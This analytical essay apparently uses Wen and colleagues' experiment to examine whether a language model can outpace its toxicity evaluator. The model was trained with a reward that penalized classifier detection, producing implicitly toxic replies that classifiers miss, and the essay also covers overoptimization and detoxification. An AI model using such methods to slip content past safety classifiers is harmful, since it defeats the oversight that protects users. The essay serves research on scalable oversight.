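# Implicit toxicity as a small-scale case of a generator outpacing its evaluator

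## What it means for a generator to outpace its evaluator

A toxicity classifier is a model that predicts whether a piece of text is toxic, which roughly means insulting, hateful or threatening. Publishers use them to moderate comments, and language model developers use them to filter training data and check their models' output. In *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to write replies that human readers judged toxic but that five classifiers, including Google's and OpenAI's, mostly classified as harmless.

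A generator outpaces its evaluator only if the evaluator's verdicts get worse as the generator improves or as training goes on. The generator here is the model that produces the text, and the evaluator is whatever judges it: a classifier, another language model or a person. An evaluator with a high but constant error rate is poor, but it has not been outpaced. A trained model's toxic text may pass the classifiers because the generator has outpaced them or because they were always bad at judging this sort of text. In the first case, the experiment is a small-scale version of a much larger worry, that people will have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot reliably judge. In the second, training only exposed an existing weakness, and better data may fix it.

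### Toxicity without toxic words

Implicit toxicity is text that insults, demeans or endorses harm by implication, without overtly abusive words. Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) give a mild example in *Social Bias Frames*: "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women." The wording isn't rude, but most listeners will infer that women candidates are less qualified, because the sentence only makes sense if hiring more of them would require lower standards. According to Wen and colleagues, implicit toxicity usually relies on euphemism, sarcasm, metaphor, circumlocution and knowledge from outside the text, such as social norms. Implicit hate speech is a narrower category, which ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) define in *Latent Hatred* as coded or indirect language that disparages people based on protected characteristics such as race or gender. They point out that it gives the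 speaker plausible deniability.

Flagging such text and understanding it are different skills. Sap and colleagues fine-tuned two early OpenAI language models on annotated social media posts. The better one scored about 79 on F1 (a measure that combines false alarms and misses, where 100 is perfect) at deciding whether a post was offensive, but both models did poorly at writing out what a post implied. Many of the posts contained open abuse, so the F1 score is a weak guide to performance on posts that were only implicitly offensive.

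The main measure of failure is the miss rate, which is the share of outputs that have a toxic reference label but that the evaluator passes as non-toxic. Papers that attack classifiers report the same quantity as the attack success rate. The reference label normally comes from human annotators, who do not always agree. When ElSherief and colleagues had three people sort each tweet into explicit hate, implicit hate or no hate, a majority agreed on 95.3% of the tweets, but all three agreed on only 45.6%.

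### From word lists to prompted models

The simplest detector is a list of slurs and a search function. *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science* (2021), an overview of the field, says word lists are easy to build and explain but cannot find hate that contains no slur. Word lists also flag much that is not hate. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) drew about 25,000 tweets that each contained a term from the large Hatebase list and had at least three people label each one. The majority label was hate speech for only 5% of the tweets, and most of the rest were offensive in some other way.

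Researchers then turned to classifiers that learn from labelled examples. Davidson and colleagues' classifier, trained on their tweets, still misclassified almost 40% of the hate speech, and the hateful tweets it labelled harmless tended to contain no slurs or curse words. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) got better results with personal attacks on Wikipedia. They collected over 100,000 human-labelled comments and trained a classifier that did about as well as three crowd-workers combined. In 2017, Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that took part in that work, launched the Perspective API, a free service that gives any short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1.

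Transformers came next. Developers first train these neural networks on large amounts of general text, then fine-tune them by training them further on labelled comments. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) rebuilt Perspective around a single multilingual transformer that works on characters instead of words, and tested it on covert toxicity and deliberate misspellings as well as ordinary abuse. The most recent approach replaces the specialised classifier with a general language model, which receives the text and a prompt asking whether the text is toxic. Some open-weight models built for moderation, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, also take the definition of forbidden content in the prompt. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) observe in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that this lets whoever writes the prompt choose the definition.

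Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service and offers no direct help with migration. Many of the older experiments used Perspective as an evaluator. Jigsaw retrained the model over the years without version numbers, and Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored a standard set of test prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A miss rate measured against Perspective therefore applies only to the version running at the time, and nobody will be able to measure it again after the shutdown.

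### Training a model against a score

A classifier that only filters comments does not change the generator, but developers can also use an evaluator's score to train the generator. In reinforcement learning, the generator is called the policy, and a simplified round of training runs as follows.

1. The policy writes several outputs for a prompt.
2. The evaluator gives each output a score.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.
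4. A penalty reduces the reward in proportion to how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

In symbols, training pushes up the quantity

average of R(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where R(x, y) is the score of output y for prompt x, π is the policy now, π₀ is the policy at the start, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. To estimate it, take outputs that the current policy writes, compare the logarithm of each one's probability under π with the logarithm under π₀, and average the difference. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero at the start of training, and at one nat the policy's typical output has become about 2.7 times as probable as it was originally.

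Best-of-n sampling, a cruder method, gives a sense of the scale. It draws n outputs from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. Its divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 nats for n = 60,000.

The score is the algorithm's only information about quality, so training makes a high-scoring output more probable even if it scored well for a bad reason. The KL penalty limits this effect, but it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones because it measures only the size of the change.

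Developers rarely have a formula for what they want, so R is often a reward model. People or another model compare pairs of outputs, and the reward model learns to score the preferred output higher. In the standard version, the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a judge would prefer the first output, with equal scores meaning even odds. Training then penalises the reward model for assigning low probability to the judge's choice.

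The proxy reward is the score that training directly raises. It stands in for the gold reward, a more trusted score that would ideally come from people's considered judgement. Because people are slow and expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in their place. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, then tracked both scores while optimizing against a proxy. "Gold" here means only "better than the proxy", so the gold reward can also be wrong.

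Overoptimization occurs when training keeps raising the proxy reward after the gold reward has begun to fall. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao and colleagues illustrate it with answer length. Suppose longer answers were always better in a reward model's training examples, so the model learned to reward length itself. Optimizing against that model would at first produce fuller answers, but eventually it would produce padding, even as the scores kept rising.

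Scalable oversight methods are meant to let a weaker supervisor reliably judge a stronger system. They address a problem that would remain even if a reward model never departed from the human labels. The labels themselves may not reflect what the labellers wanted, because people sometimes choose an output that only appears to do the job. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A reward model that perfectly copied those labellers' judgement would have rewarded the same trick. The experiment by Gao and colleagues cannot capture such labelling errors, because it defines the gold model's verdict as the truth.

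### Four reasons an evaluator may fail

Several different faults in the evaluator could cause a high miss rate, and they have different implications for supervising stronger systems.

In a capability gap, the evaluator errs because it cannot work out what the output means or whether it is right. Wen and colleagues describe a likely instance. One of their evaluators, an OpenAI language model prompted to act as a classifier, missed toxic replies but detected them once the researchers added their own written analysis to the prompt. The replies had not changed, so the model seems to have failed to make the inference itself. The evidence is weak, however, because it comes from a handful of inspected examples and because an analysis of why a reply is toxic nearly gives the model the answer.

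In a coverage gap, the evaluator's training data lacked a certain kind of output, though a model of its size could learn to judge it. Early hate speech datasets made such gaps almost certain because researchers built them by searching for offensive words. ElSherief and colleagues found expletives in 69.8% of the hateful tweets in the dataset of Davidson and colleagues, compared with 3.2% in their own collection of mostly implicit hate. Training on the first dataset does little to teach a classifier to recognize hate that lacks such words. Coverage gaps can also appear when the setting changes. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safety evaluation, reports that models trained on existing datasets of harmful content did poorly on real conversations between users and chatbots. Showing that a failure comes from a coverage gap requires retraining a model of similar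 size on the missing material and checking whether its performance recovers.

A definition gap exists where the evaluator disagrees with the reference label because the two use different definitions or thresholds. Perspective had such a gap. Jigsaw told users that a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, either criterion was enough under the annotation scheme behind the training labels. A user who relied on the public definition would count some of Perspective's verdicts as errors. Such gaps are easy to confuse with incapacity. In *HateDay* (2024), a dataset that represents one day on Twitter, 32.3% of the 50 tweets that detectors scored as most hateful were, on average across languages and countries, offensive but not hateful. The detectors may have learned a broader notion of hate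 from their training labels, or they may be unable to tell the two apart, and the scores alone are not enough to determine which.

Finally, an information gap arises when the evaluator receives less information than the reference judge. The reply "I completely agree" is harmless on its own but toxic beneath a message that demeans someone, and an evaluator that receives only the reply cannot distinguish the two cases. Perspective scored text without the speaker, the target or the earlier conversation. It also scored only the first 501 characters, a limit that Hartmann and colleagues say the published documentation omits. A far more capable model under the same restriction would also have missed anything after that point.

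Of these gaps, scalable oversight mainly concerns the capability gap. The others can be expensive to close, but they don't require a more capable evaluator, only collecting and labeling the missing kind of text, agreeing on a definition, or supplying the conversation. Closing a coverage gap does require someone who can label the new examples correctly. People can usually do this for toxic text. For a long proof or a large body of code, there may be nobody available who can do it at reasonable cost, in which case the shortage of data is itself the result of a capability gap among the labelers.

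### Five questions to put to each case

Experiments in which a generator gets past an evaluator can look alike in their headline numbers. These questions help to tell them apart.

1. Did training reward the fault, or did the fault arise under an objective meant to prevent it? If researchers reward a model for toxicity that classifiers miss, its success proves that such text exists and that training can reach it. It is more troubling if developers train a model to be harmless and it becomes harmful in ways that the score fails to register, because then the safeguard itself has done the damage.

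2. Which gap is at work? The cleanest evidence comes from changing one thing at a time. Give the evaluator the conversation, or the annotators' definition, or training examples of the missing kind, and see which change brings the miss rate down.

3. Can a more careful judge still see the fault? Whenever researchers report a miss rate, some better-placed judge supplied the reference label, so every measured case is one in which the fault was visible to somebody. The situation that scalable oversight is meant for, where no such judge is at hand, is much harder to put a number on.

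4. Does the fault grow with optimization, and with the size of the generator? These are separate quantities. One is how hard training has pushed against the score, and the other is how capable the generator was to begin with. If the miss rate is as high before training as after it, and as high for a small generator as for a large one, the evaluator had a hole and nobody outpaced it.

5. Does retraining the evaluator remove the fault, and for how long? An evaluator that has learned from one generator's outputs will often catch more of the same. But developers or attackers can then train the generator against the new evaluator, so a single successful repair leaves open whether the next one will be easier or harder.

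## A language model trained to be toxic without being flagged

Wen and colleagues rewarded their model for writing toxic text that classifiers would pass, so their results cannot show that ordinary safety training makes a model covertly toxic. The experiment measures how often 2023 classifiers missed such text, how much further training raised that rate, and how hard it was to repair one of the classifiers. In one variant, the researchers did not reward toxicity and rewarded the model only for a low classifier score, which is closer to what the developer of a harmless chatbot might do.

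### What prompting alone achieved

Before doing any training, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI then offered through ChatGPT, to answer provocative messages with implicitly toxic replies. Human annotators judged 57% of the replies toxic. The five classifiers missed between 58% and 97% of those, so most of the failure existed before anyone optimized a model against a classifier.

The messages came from the Bot-Adversarial dataset (BAD), which holds nearly 6,000 conversations between chatbots and crowdworkers who were told to provoke them into toxic answers. Wen and colleagues kept the workers' side of the conversations, removed empty greetings, and set aside 311 messages for testing. Because the workers were trying to elicit toxicity, the share of toxic replies doesn't measure how often a model would offend an ordinary user.

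Two of the evaluators were public services, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation. The researchers built two more by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base, a small transformer with 125 million parameters. They trained one copy on BAD and the other on ToxiGen, a collection of benign and toxic machine-written statements about minority groups. The toxicity in ToxiGen is almost always implicit. The fifth evaluator was Davinci003, an OpenAI language model, which they prompted to act as a classifier.

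Three annotators marked each reply as toxic or non-toxic to provide the reference labels. They were college students majoring in English, recruited through an annotation company, and their agreement was moderate to substantial on a standard measure. Their instructions defined toxicity broadly, to include disrespect that makes the user uncomfortable, bias against social groups, agreement with a toxic message, and biased or misleading opinions on sensitive topics such as politics. A moderation service built to catch hatred and threats could pass some of these replies even if it interpreted them correctly.

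### How the training worked

The generator was LLaMA-13B, a language model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. Training had three stages.

1. LLaMA-13B learned to imitate replies that GPT-3.5-turbo had written on request. This supervised model is the baseline for everything that follows.
2. The researchers sampled several replies to each prompt and had GPT-3.5-turbo sort them into implicitly toxic, explicitly toxic and non-toxic. A reward model, also built on LLaMA-13B, learned to score the implicitly toxic replies highest.
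3. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the generator to raise a combined reward.

In outline, the combined reward was

R(x, y) − α · P(toxic | x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where R is the learned preference for implicit toxicity, P is the probability of toxicity according to the BAD classifier, and the last term is the usual KL penalty. The weight α sets how much the classifier's score counts. The starting point π₀ was the supervised model, which already wrote toxic replies more often than not, so the penalty held the generator close to a toxic model.

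Wen and colleagues needed both of the first two terms. A classifier that can't detect implicit toxicity gives low scores to both subtle insults and harmless remarks, and harmless remarks are easier to write, so the learned preference was needed to keep the generator toxic. But that preference relied on a rule about the absence of openly offensive words, and the better classifiers could already catch some of the text that satisfied the rule. The classifier term pushed the generator away from that text.

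The reward model learned from poor labels. In the researchers' tests, GPT-3.5-turbo, which supplied the labels, recognized only 68.8% of the toxic replies it had produced. When they reviewed its labels by hand, nearly 30% of the replies it had called non-toxic were implicitly toxic. The reward model therefore learned to give lower scores to some of the subtlest toxicity, because GPT-3.5-turbo had the same weakness as the classifiers under attack. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this limited the training, and suggest GPT-4 or human experts as better labellers. An attacker with better labels could probably have reached higher miss rates with the same generator.

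### One classifier lost far more than the others

The figures in the table are miss rates, in percent. Only the BAD classifier took part in training.

| Evaluator | GPT-3.5-turbo, prompted | LLaMA-13B, supervised | LLaMA-13B, after reinforcement learning | Change from supervised (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAD classifier | 64.09 | 64.29 | 90.16 | +25.87 |
| ToxiGen classifier | 75.14 | 69.05 | 82.51 | +13.46 |
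| Davinci003 | 58.47 | 58.34 | 62.85 | +4.51 |
| Moderation | 96.69 | 94.64 | 97.81 | +3.17 |
| Perspective | 96.69 | 97.03 | 99.55 | +2.52 |

Wen and colleagues report in their abstract that the BAD classifier missed 90.04% of toxic replies after the language model was trained. The 90.16% in their results is more likely to be right, because it matches 165 misses among 183 toxic replies, and 183 is 58.84% of the 311 test prompts.

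The BAD classifier's miss rate rose by about 26 points, while the miss rates of the four held-out evaluators rose by about 6 points on average. If training had simply made the replies harder for any evaluator to judge, the increases should have been more even. Part of the difference is a ceiling effect, because Perspective and Moderation already missed nearly all the toxic replies, so their miss rates could not rise much. Perspective caught only about 5 of the supervised model's 168 toxic replies, and about 1 of 183 after the training. Moderation went from catching 9 to catching 4.

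That leaves two held-out evaluators that could have got substantially worse, and only the ToxiGen classifier clearly did. Its miss rate rose by about three standard errors, compared with about six for the BAD classifier. Davinci003's miss rate rose by 4.5 points, which could easily be chance, since with 168 toxic replies before training and 183 after, the standard error of the difference is around 5 points. Wen and colleagues conclude that the effect generalizes to classifiers that played no part in training. All five miss rates did rise, but the clear evidence for transfer comes from a single classifier, which is a copy of RoBERTa-base, like the BAD classifier. Two small networks of the same design, fine-tuned on different data, might well both miss toxic replies that a large language model would catch.

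Davinci003 is the most relevant evaluator for the comparison with scalable oversight because it was the only general language model among them. It missed well over half of the toxic replies after the generator's reinforcement learning, but it had missed about as many before. By the previous section's definition of "outpace", training outpaced the BAD classifier, but there is little sign that it outpaced Davinci003.

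### What happened when only the classifier's score counted

The researchers also trained versions of the generator with parts of the reward left out. For each version, they report the share of replies that were toxic and the average miss rate over the five evaluators. Miss rates alone are hard to compare because the share of toxic replies differs so much between versions. Multiplying the two figures gives the number of toxic replies that an average evaluator would miss per 100 replies.

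| Training | Toxic replies per 100 | Missed | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 54.0 | 41.4 | 12.6 |
| Low BAD score alone | 20.9 | 18.0 | 2.9 |
| Learned preference alone | 54.6 | 44.6 | 10.0 |
| Full reward | 58.8 | 50.9 | 7.9 |

A developer who wants a harmless model might train it to get a low toxicity score and check the result with classifiers like these. Detected toxicity falls from 12.6 replies per 100 to 2.9, a drop of about 77%. Toxicity as judged by human annotators falls from 54.0 to 20.9, or about 61%. The developer would overestimate the improvement and badly underestimate how much toxicity was left, but training against the naive proxy did reduce toxicity as the annotators judged it.

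In this version, the number of missed toxic replies fell by more than half, from 41.4 to 18.0 per 100. The miss rate still rose from 77% to 86%, almost exactly as high as under the full reward, because detected replies fell by an even larger proportion. A reader who saw only the miss rate might wrongly conclude that training had replaced detected toxic replies with undetected ones.

A classifier could help to remove toxicity that classifiers miss, because the training signal was a probability. A classifier too weak to flag a toxic reply could still score it as more toxic than a harmless one. If the BAD classifier gave a missed reply a 0.3 probability of being toxic and a harmless reply 0.01, training would still favour the harmless reply.

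This variant is an imperfect model of safety training. The generator had just been trained to be toxic, a penalty discouraged it from moving away from that state, and every prompt came from someone trying to provoke it. These conditions probably left more toxicity than a developer would see if they started from an ordinary model, as studies of detoxification proper do. The averages may also understate the BAD classifier's error as a proxy for toxicity. A developer who used that classifier for both training and testing would probably have seen a larger apparent drop than 77%, because that average includes four other evaluators that the generator wasn't trained against. Wen and colleagues don't break down this variant's results by evaluator, so the size of the extra error is unknown.

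*Harder to Defend* (Kang, Lu et al., 2026) reports a similar comparison in Chinese. When the reward was for low detection alone, 9.60% of outputs were toxic, compared with 77.51% under the full reward.

The full reward had the opposite effect, raising missed toxic replies from 41.4 per 100 for the supervised model to 50.9. About half of the increase came from replies that an average evaluator would previously have caught, and the other half from a higher share of toxic replies overall. The second half is less certain because that share rose from 54.0% to 58.8% on 311 prompts, only a little more than one standard error.

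Both parts of the reward helped the model evade detection. The learned preference alone raised the average miss rate by about 5 points, and adding the BAD classifier raised it by about 5 more. So a generator can become harder to detect just by getting better at a style that evaluators handle badly, even if its training uses no evaluator's score.

### More optimization and larger generators

An intermediate baseline suggests that the miss rate rose in small steps as optimization increased. Wen and colleagues had the supervised model write five replies to each prompt, kept the one that the reward model scored highest, and trained the model further on those replies. This is a mild form of optimization against the learned preference. The average miss rate rose from 76.7% for the supervised model to 79.1% with this method, 81.8% with reinforcement learning on the same preference, and 86.6% with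 the full reward.

The generator's replies also became less varied as optimization increased. The share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 0.91 in the supervised model's replies to 0.85 after reinforcement learning. Less variety gives a defender a narrower range of replies to learn, but the loss was modest, and the replies still covered all four of the annotators' categories in roughly the same proportions as GPT-3.5-turbo's.

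The experiment came closest to showing overoptimization when Wen and colleagues varied the KL penalty. As they strengthened it, the learned reward and the share of toxic replies fell, while the BAD classifier's miss rate rose and then fell. The generator with the weakest penalty, which was free to move furthest from its starting point, therefore scored best on the learned reward but got past the classifier less often than a more constrained one. Wen and colleagues attribute this to overoptimization, and the pattern fits, although they compared separately trained models and did not follow a trusted score through a single run. If they are right, the attack got worse because the generator was optimized too far for the learned reward, which was only a proxy for toxicity that classifiers miss.

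The weight on the classifier's score involved a similar trade-off. Up to a point, increasing it raised the miss rate while the share of toxic replies stayed about the same. Beyond that point, the generator became markedly less toxic, as one would expect from the results of the version trained only on the classifier's score.

Wen and colleagues repeated the training on the same data with models from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. The miss rate rose steadily with model size, and the largest model also produced the highest share of toxic replies. Reinforcement learning raised the miss rate considerably at every size.

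This result most resembles the larger worry, in which a fixed evaluator faces ever more capable generators. But it is hard to say how much of it is due to the generator. In the main experiment, the researchers built the reward model from the supervised generator itself. They say they held the data constant across generator sizes, but not whether they held the reward model constant. If they followed the same recipe at every size, the smaller generators also learned from smaller and presumably worse reward models. The larger generators may have been better at writing implicit toxicity, or they may just have had better reward models.

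Their explanation is that larger models absorb more figurative language and background knowledge in pretraining. To check this, they took toxic replies to 50 sampled prompts from the smallest and largest trained models and counted rhetorical devices, such as sarcasm and euphemism, by hand. The small model used an average of 0.89 devices per reply, mainly sarcasm, while the large one used 1.40 and drew on a wider range. This is decent evidence that the larger model wrote with more variety, but it doesn't establish that variety was why the classifiers failed, since nobody compared the devices in missed replies with those in detected ones. It also doesn't separate the generator's ability from the reward model's.

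### Were the classifiers just weak?

The experiment would have little to do with supervising capable systems if its evaluators were little more than sophisticated word lists that any fluent writer could have fooled. Wen and colleagues argue that they were not, citing the classifiers' impressive performance on earlier benchmarks, including implicit ones, but their own figures support this for only some of the five classifiers.

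Davinci003 missed 9% of the toxic examples in ToxiGen and 11% of those in the mostly implicit hate dataset that ElSherief and colleagues collected. The BAD classifier missed 21% and 16%. Neither could have done so well by detecting slurs alone. The ToxiGen classifier missed 34% and 42%. Perspective and Moderation missed between 68% and 75%, so they already often failed to detect implicit hate before Wen and colleagues generated any text.

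Perspective fits the sceptic's description best. It missed only 14% of a set of tweets that Davidson and colleagues had gathered by searching for offensive terms, but 73% of the implicit hate. Moderation's results are harder to explain because it also missed 73% of the openly offensive tweets, most of which a crude word-matcher would have caught. Davidson and colleagues' annotators labelled few of those tweets as hate speech, so Moderation may have been applying a narrower definition or a higher threshold. Its near-total failure on the generated replies could have the same cause, and would then be little evidence about its ability to interpret them.

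The retraining experiment gives a much clearer answer for the BAD classifier, which did well on older implicit hate but then failed badly. Wen and colleagues collected 4,000 human-labelled examples, half from GPT-3.5-turbo and half from the LLaMA-13B generator after reinforcement learning. They added these to the BAD dataset and fine-tuned a fresh copy of RoBERTa-base on the combined data. The next table gives recall, the percentage of toxic replies an evaluator catches (100 minus the miss rate).

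| Evaluator | BAD test data | GPT-3.5-turbo replies | Replies after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAD classifier | 75.15 | 35.91 | 9.84 |
| Davinci003 | 70.62 | 41.53 | 37.16 |
| Retrained, without the optimized replies | 76.31 | 80.11 | 71.58 |
| Retrained on everything | 78.16 | 82.32 | 78.69 |

The original BAD classifier caught 18 of the 183 toxic replies from the optimized generator, and the retrained one caught 144. Both were RoBERTa-base models with 125 million parameters, about a hundredth the size of the generator. A classifier of that size could evidently learn to flag most of this text, and the original had failed because its training data contained too few similar examples.

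The third row is stronger evidence. With the optimized generator's replies left out of its training data, the new classifier still caught 131 of the 183, or 71.58%. It had learned most of what it needed from the replies of GPT-3.5-turbo, which was only prompted. Reinforcement learning had therefore moved the generator towards replies that the BAD classifier in particular scored low, but they remained similar enough to GPT-3.5-turbo's for a classifier trained on those to recognize most of them. They were not a new kind of toxicity that a classifier could learn only from the optimized generator's own replies. Adding those replies to the training data raised the detection rate by about 7 points, and even that difference is uncertain with so few test replies.

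These figures cover only toxic text, which is a serious limitation. Wen and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for the retrained classifier, and a classifier that flagged everything would have scored 100% in every column. Stable recall on the BAD test data doesn't rule out some over-flagging, because recall there also measures only toxic text. The classifier may have learned to treat the polished, slightly arch tone of the generated replies as a sign of toxicity. Annotators judged about 40% of the optimized generator's replies non-toxic, and the obvious check would have been to count how many of those the retrained classifier flagged. The coverage explanation is still the most plausible, but 78.69% may overstate how well the retrained classifier would work as a filter.

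The labels are another source of doubt. Some are public on the *Implicit Toxicity* page of Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets. Some replies marked as toxic there are only mildly condescending, while a few marked as non-toxic repeat a prejudice about a group. With labels this inconsistent, some of the original misses must be disagreements over what counts as toxic. Retraining on labels of the same kind would also remove these disagreements, because it teaches the classifier the annotators' standard as well as the kind of text it was missing. Part of the jump from 18 to 144 could therefore come from the classifier learning the annotators' definition of toxicity, and the experiment can't show how much.

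In *BiasGuard*, Fan, Chen and Liu (2025) tested a newer evaluator, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on Wen and colleagues' data. It agreed with the reference labels 54% of the time when prompted to judge bias, and 75% when also given written criteria. Its false-alarm rate barely changed, so it had not simply become more willing to flag text. The improvement suggests that a definition gap explains many of the disagreements. But the criteria also included instructions to work through a sentence's structure and the speaker's intention before deciding, so they helped the model with the inference as well as the definition.

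An information gap probably contributed less. About 23% of the optimized generator's toxic replies agreed with a toxic message, and such a reply can look harmless to an evaluator that doesn't see the message. Wen and colleagues gave Davinci003 both sides of the exchange, and their reward formula also includes the context in the BAD classifier's input. They don't specify what the other three evaluators received. Even if those three saw only the reply, missing context can hardly explain why Perspective passed almost everything.

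It is unclear why Davinci003 failed. Wen and colleagues did not retrain it. It caught some replies once they supplied a written analysis, but this is only weak evidence of a capability gap. The small classifiers may have lacked examples while Davinci003 lacked the ability to make the inference unaided, or Davinci003 may mostly have disagreed with the annotators' broad definition.

The repair was possible because people could still recognise the toxicity that the classifier missed. English students with a page of instructions supplied labels good enough to retrain a classifier, even though the generator had learned to hide toxicity from one. The researchers never rewarded the generator for deceiving the annotators. Under the full reward, human-judged toxicity stayed at least as high as before, because the learned preference favoured replies whose toxicity a reader could still work out. The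 annotators' advantage therefore came from the design of the attack.

Wen and colleagues retrained the classifier once but did not then train a new generator with it in the reward. Its 78.69% recall therefore applies to text from a generator trained against the original BAD classifier. That original classifier caught 35.7% of the supervised model's toxic replies before it became a training target, and 9.8% afterwards. The experiment doesn't show whether the new classifier's recall would have fallen as much, and other researchers have since repeated the cycle of attack and retraining to find out.

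## Training a model to lower its toxicity score

Developers usually train with a toxicity classifier to make a model less toxic, either by rewarding low scores or by steering the model towards them. When researchers asked human raters, they found that toxicity had fallen. This suggests that optimizing against an imperfect classifier doesn't generally teach models to hide toxicity when nobody rewards them for hiding it. The best-documented harm comes from the classifier's false alarms, which push the model away from harmless text about certain groups of people.

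### Where the score enters

Researchers can use toxicity scores to filter a model's training data. For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) scored a large web corpus with Perspective and trained language models on the documents that scored below a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, kept only 22% of the documents.

In reinforcement learning, the score supplies the reward. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, with the reward

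1 − Perspective(y)

for each output y, less the usual KL penalty. They also tried scoring the text after every sentence and rewarding each sentence by the amount it lowered the score. Added up over a whole output, the intermediate scores cancel, so the total differs from the whole-output reward only by a constant. The sentence rewards favour the same outputs but locate the toxicity more precisely. The worst of four outputs scored 0.192 on average for the original model, 0.130 with the whole-output reward and 0.081 with the sentence rewards. Perspective also judged the results, so these figures show how far training moved the proxy, and people might have rated the same outputs quite differently.

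Preference training updates the model without a separate reward. The common version, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of completions to the same prompt, with one in each pair marked as preferred. It raises the probability of the preferred completion relative to the other, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. The developer can still use a classifier's scores to decide which completion is preferred.

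Decoding-time steering leaves the model's weights alone and changes how it picks each token, which is a word or part of a word. For *DEXPERTS*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned an "expert" model on comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and an "anti-expert" on comments that at least half had. For every candidate token, the method computes

log P(base) + α · [log P(expert) − log P(anti-expert)]

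and converts the results back into probabilities. With α set to 2, a token that is twice as probable under the anti-expert as under the expert keeps a quarter of its original weight. Reward-augmented decoding (RAD) instead has a reward model score the likeliest next tokens and adjusts their probabilities accordingly. A developer can also use best-of-n sampling and keep the output with the lowest toxicity score.

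### Human raters agreed that toxicity had fallen

Welbl and colleagues, then at DeepMind, combined three of these interventions on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They filtered the training data, and they used a separate classifier to filter the outputs, generating up to four and stopping early if one scored low enough. They also used PPLM, a steering method that adjusts the model's internal activations to lower the score from a small toxicity detector.

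They tested the models on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentence openings from the web, and generated 25 continuations for each prompt. Researchers usually report two figures for this test. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's continuations, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5. With all three interventions, the toxicity probability fell from 87% to 8% on toxic prompts and from 44% to 1% on non-toxic ones.

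Welbl and colleagues then had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations from each version of the model. High Perspective scores had become rare, so the researchers over-sampled high-scoring text and weighted the ratings to correct for it. Average toxicity according to the raters fell almost in step with the Perspective scores.

This is good evidence that the interventions reduced toxicity rather than merely hiding it. The weighted average includes the low-scoring continuations, where any hidden toxicity would be. If toxic text had only moved below the classifier's threshold, the scores would have fallen but the human ratings would not have.

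The raters may still have missed some toxicity. Their instructions closely followed Perspective's, and they were unsure whether sarcasm or discriminatory political opinions counted as toxic. Their agreement was only fair, at 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The output filter also applied little optimization pressure. By the best-of-n formula, choosing the best of four outputs moves the model by at most 0.64 nats. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, set a target of 18 nats for their reinforcement learning. They cut toxicity probability on toxic prompts from 70% to 4%, but they measured toxicity only with Perspective. The evidence from human ratings is therefore much better for light optimization than for heavy optimization.

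Liu and colleagues also used human raters, but their human and automatic evaluations measured different things. DExperts lowered toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 52% to about 13%, yet raters found its output less toxic than GPT-2's only 10% more often than the reverse. The automatic figure depends on the worst of 25 continuations, whereas the raters compared randomly chosen ones. Most single continuations of a harmless prompt are harmless with or without steering, so the raters usually had little difference to judge.

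### Most of the remaining alarms were false

After strong detoxification, human raters considered most of the continuations with a Perspective toxicity score above 0.75 to be non-toxic.

In the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, the rank correlation between human ratings and Perspective scores for these high-scoring continuations of toxic prompts fell from 0.65 to 0.13. For continuations that scored below 0.25, it rose from 0.32 to 0.59. Low scores therefore became more informative, whereas evasion should have made them less so. But the samples were small. Only about 15% of each model's 300 continuations were meant to come from the top band, and for the model that combined all three interventions, Welbl and colleagues could find only three continuations in that band.

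The overall correlation was also erratic, and stronger detoxification did not always worsen agreement. The correlation fell from 0.49 for the unmodified model to 0.17 with the strictest data filter and the output filter together, then returned to 0.49 when PPLM was added.

A high share of false alarms can be partly due to toxic texts becoming rarer. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If 100 texts in 1,000 are toxic, it flags 80 of those and 18 harmless ones, so most of its alarms are correct. If detoxification leaves only 5 toxic texts in 1,000, it flags 4 of them and about 20 harmless ones. Most alarms are now false, although the classifier's error rates are the same and the generator hasn't outpaced it.

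Arithmetic can't explain why the alarms clustered around particular words. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the unmodified model's continuations and 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5. After the strictest data filtering, it appeared in 30.2% of the high-scoring ones. The figure for "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. One member of the team read 50 continuations as a rough check and judged about a third to be false alarms, a third toxic and a third unclear.

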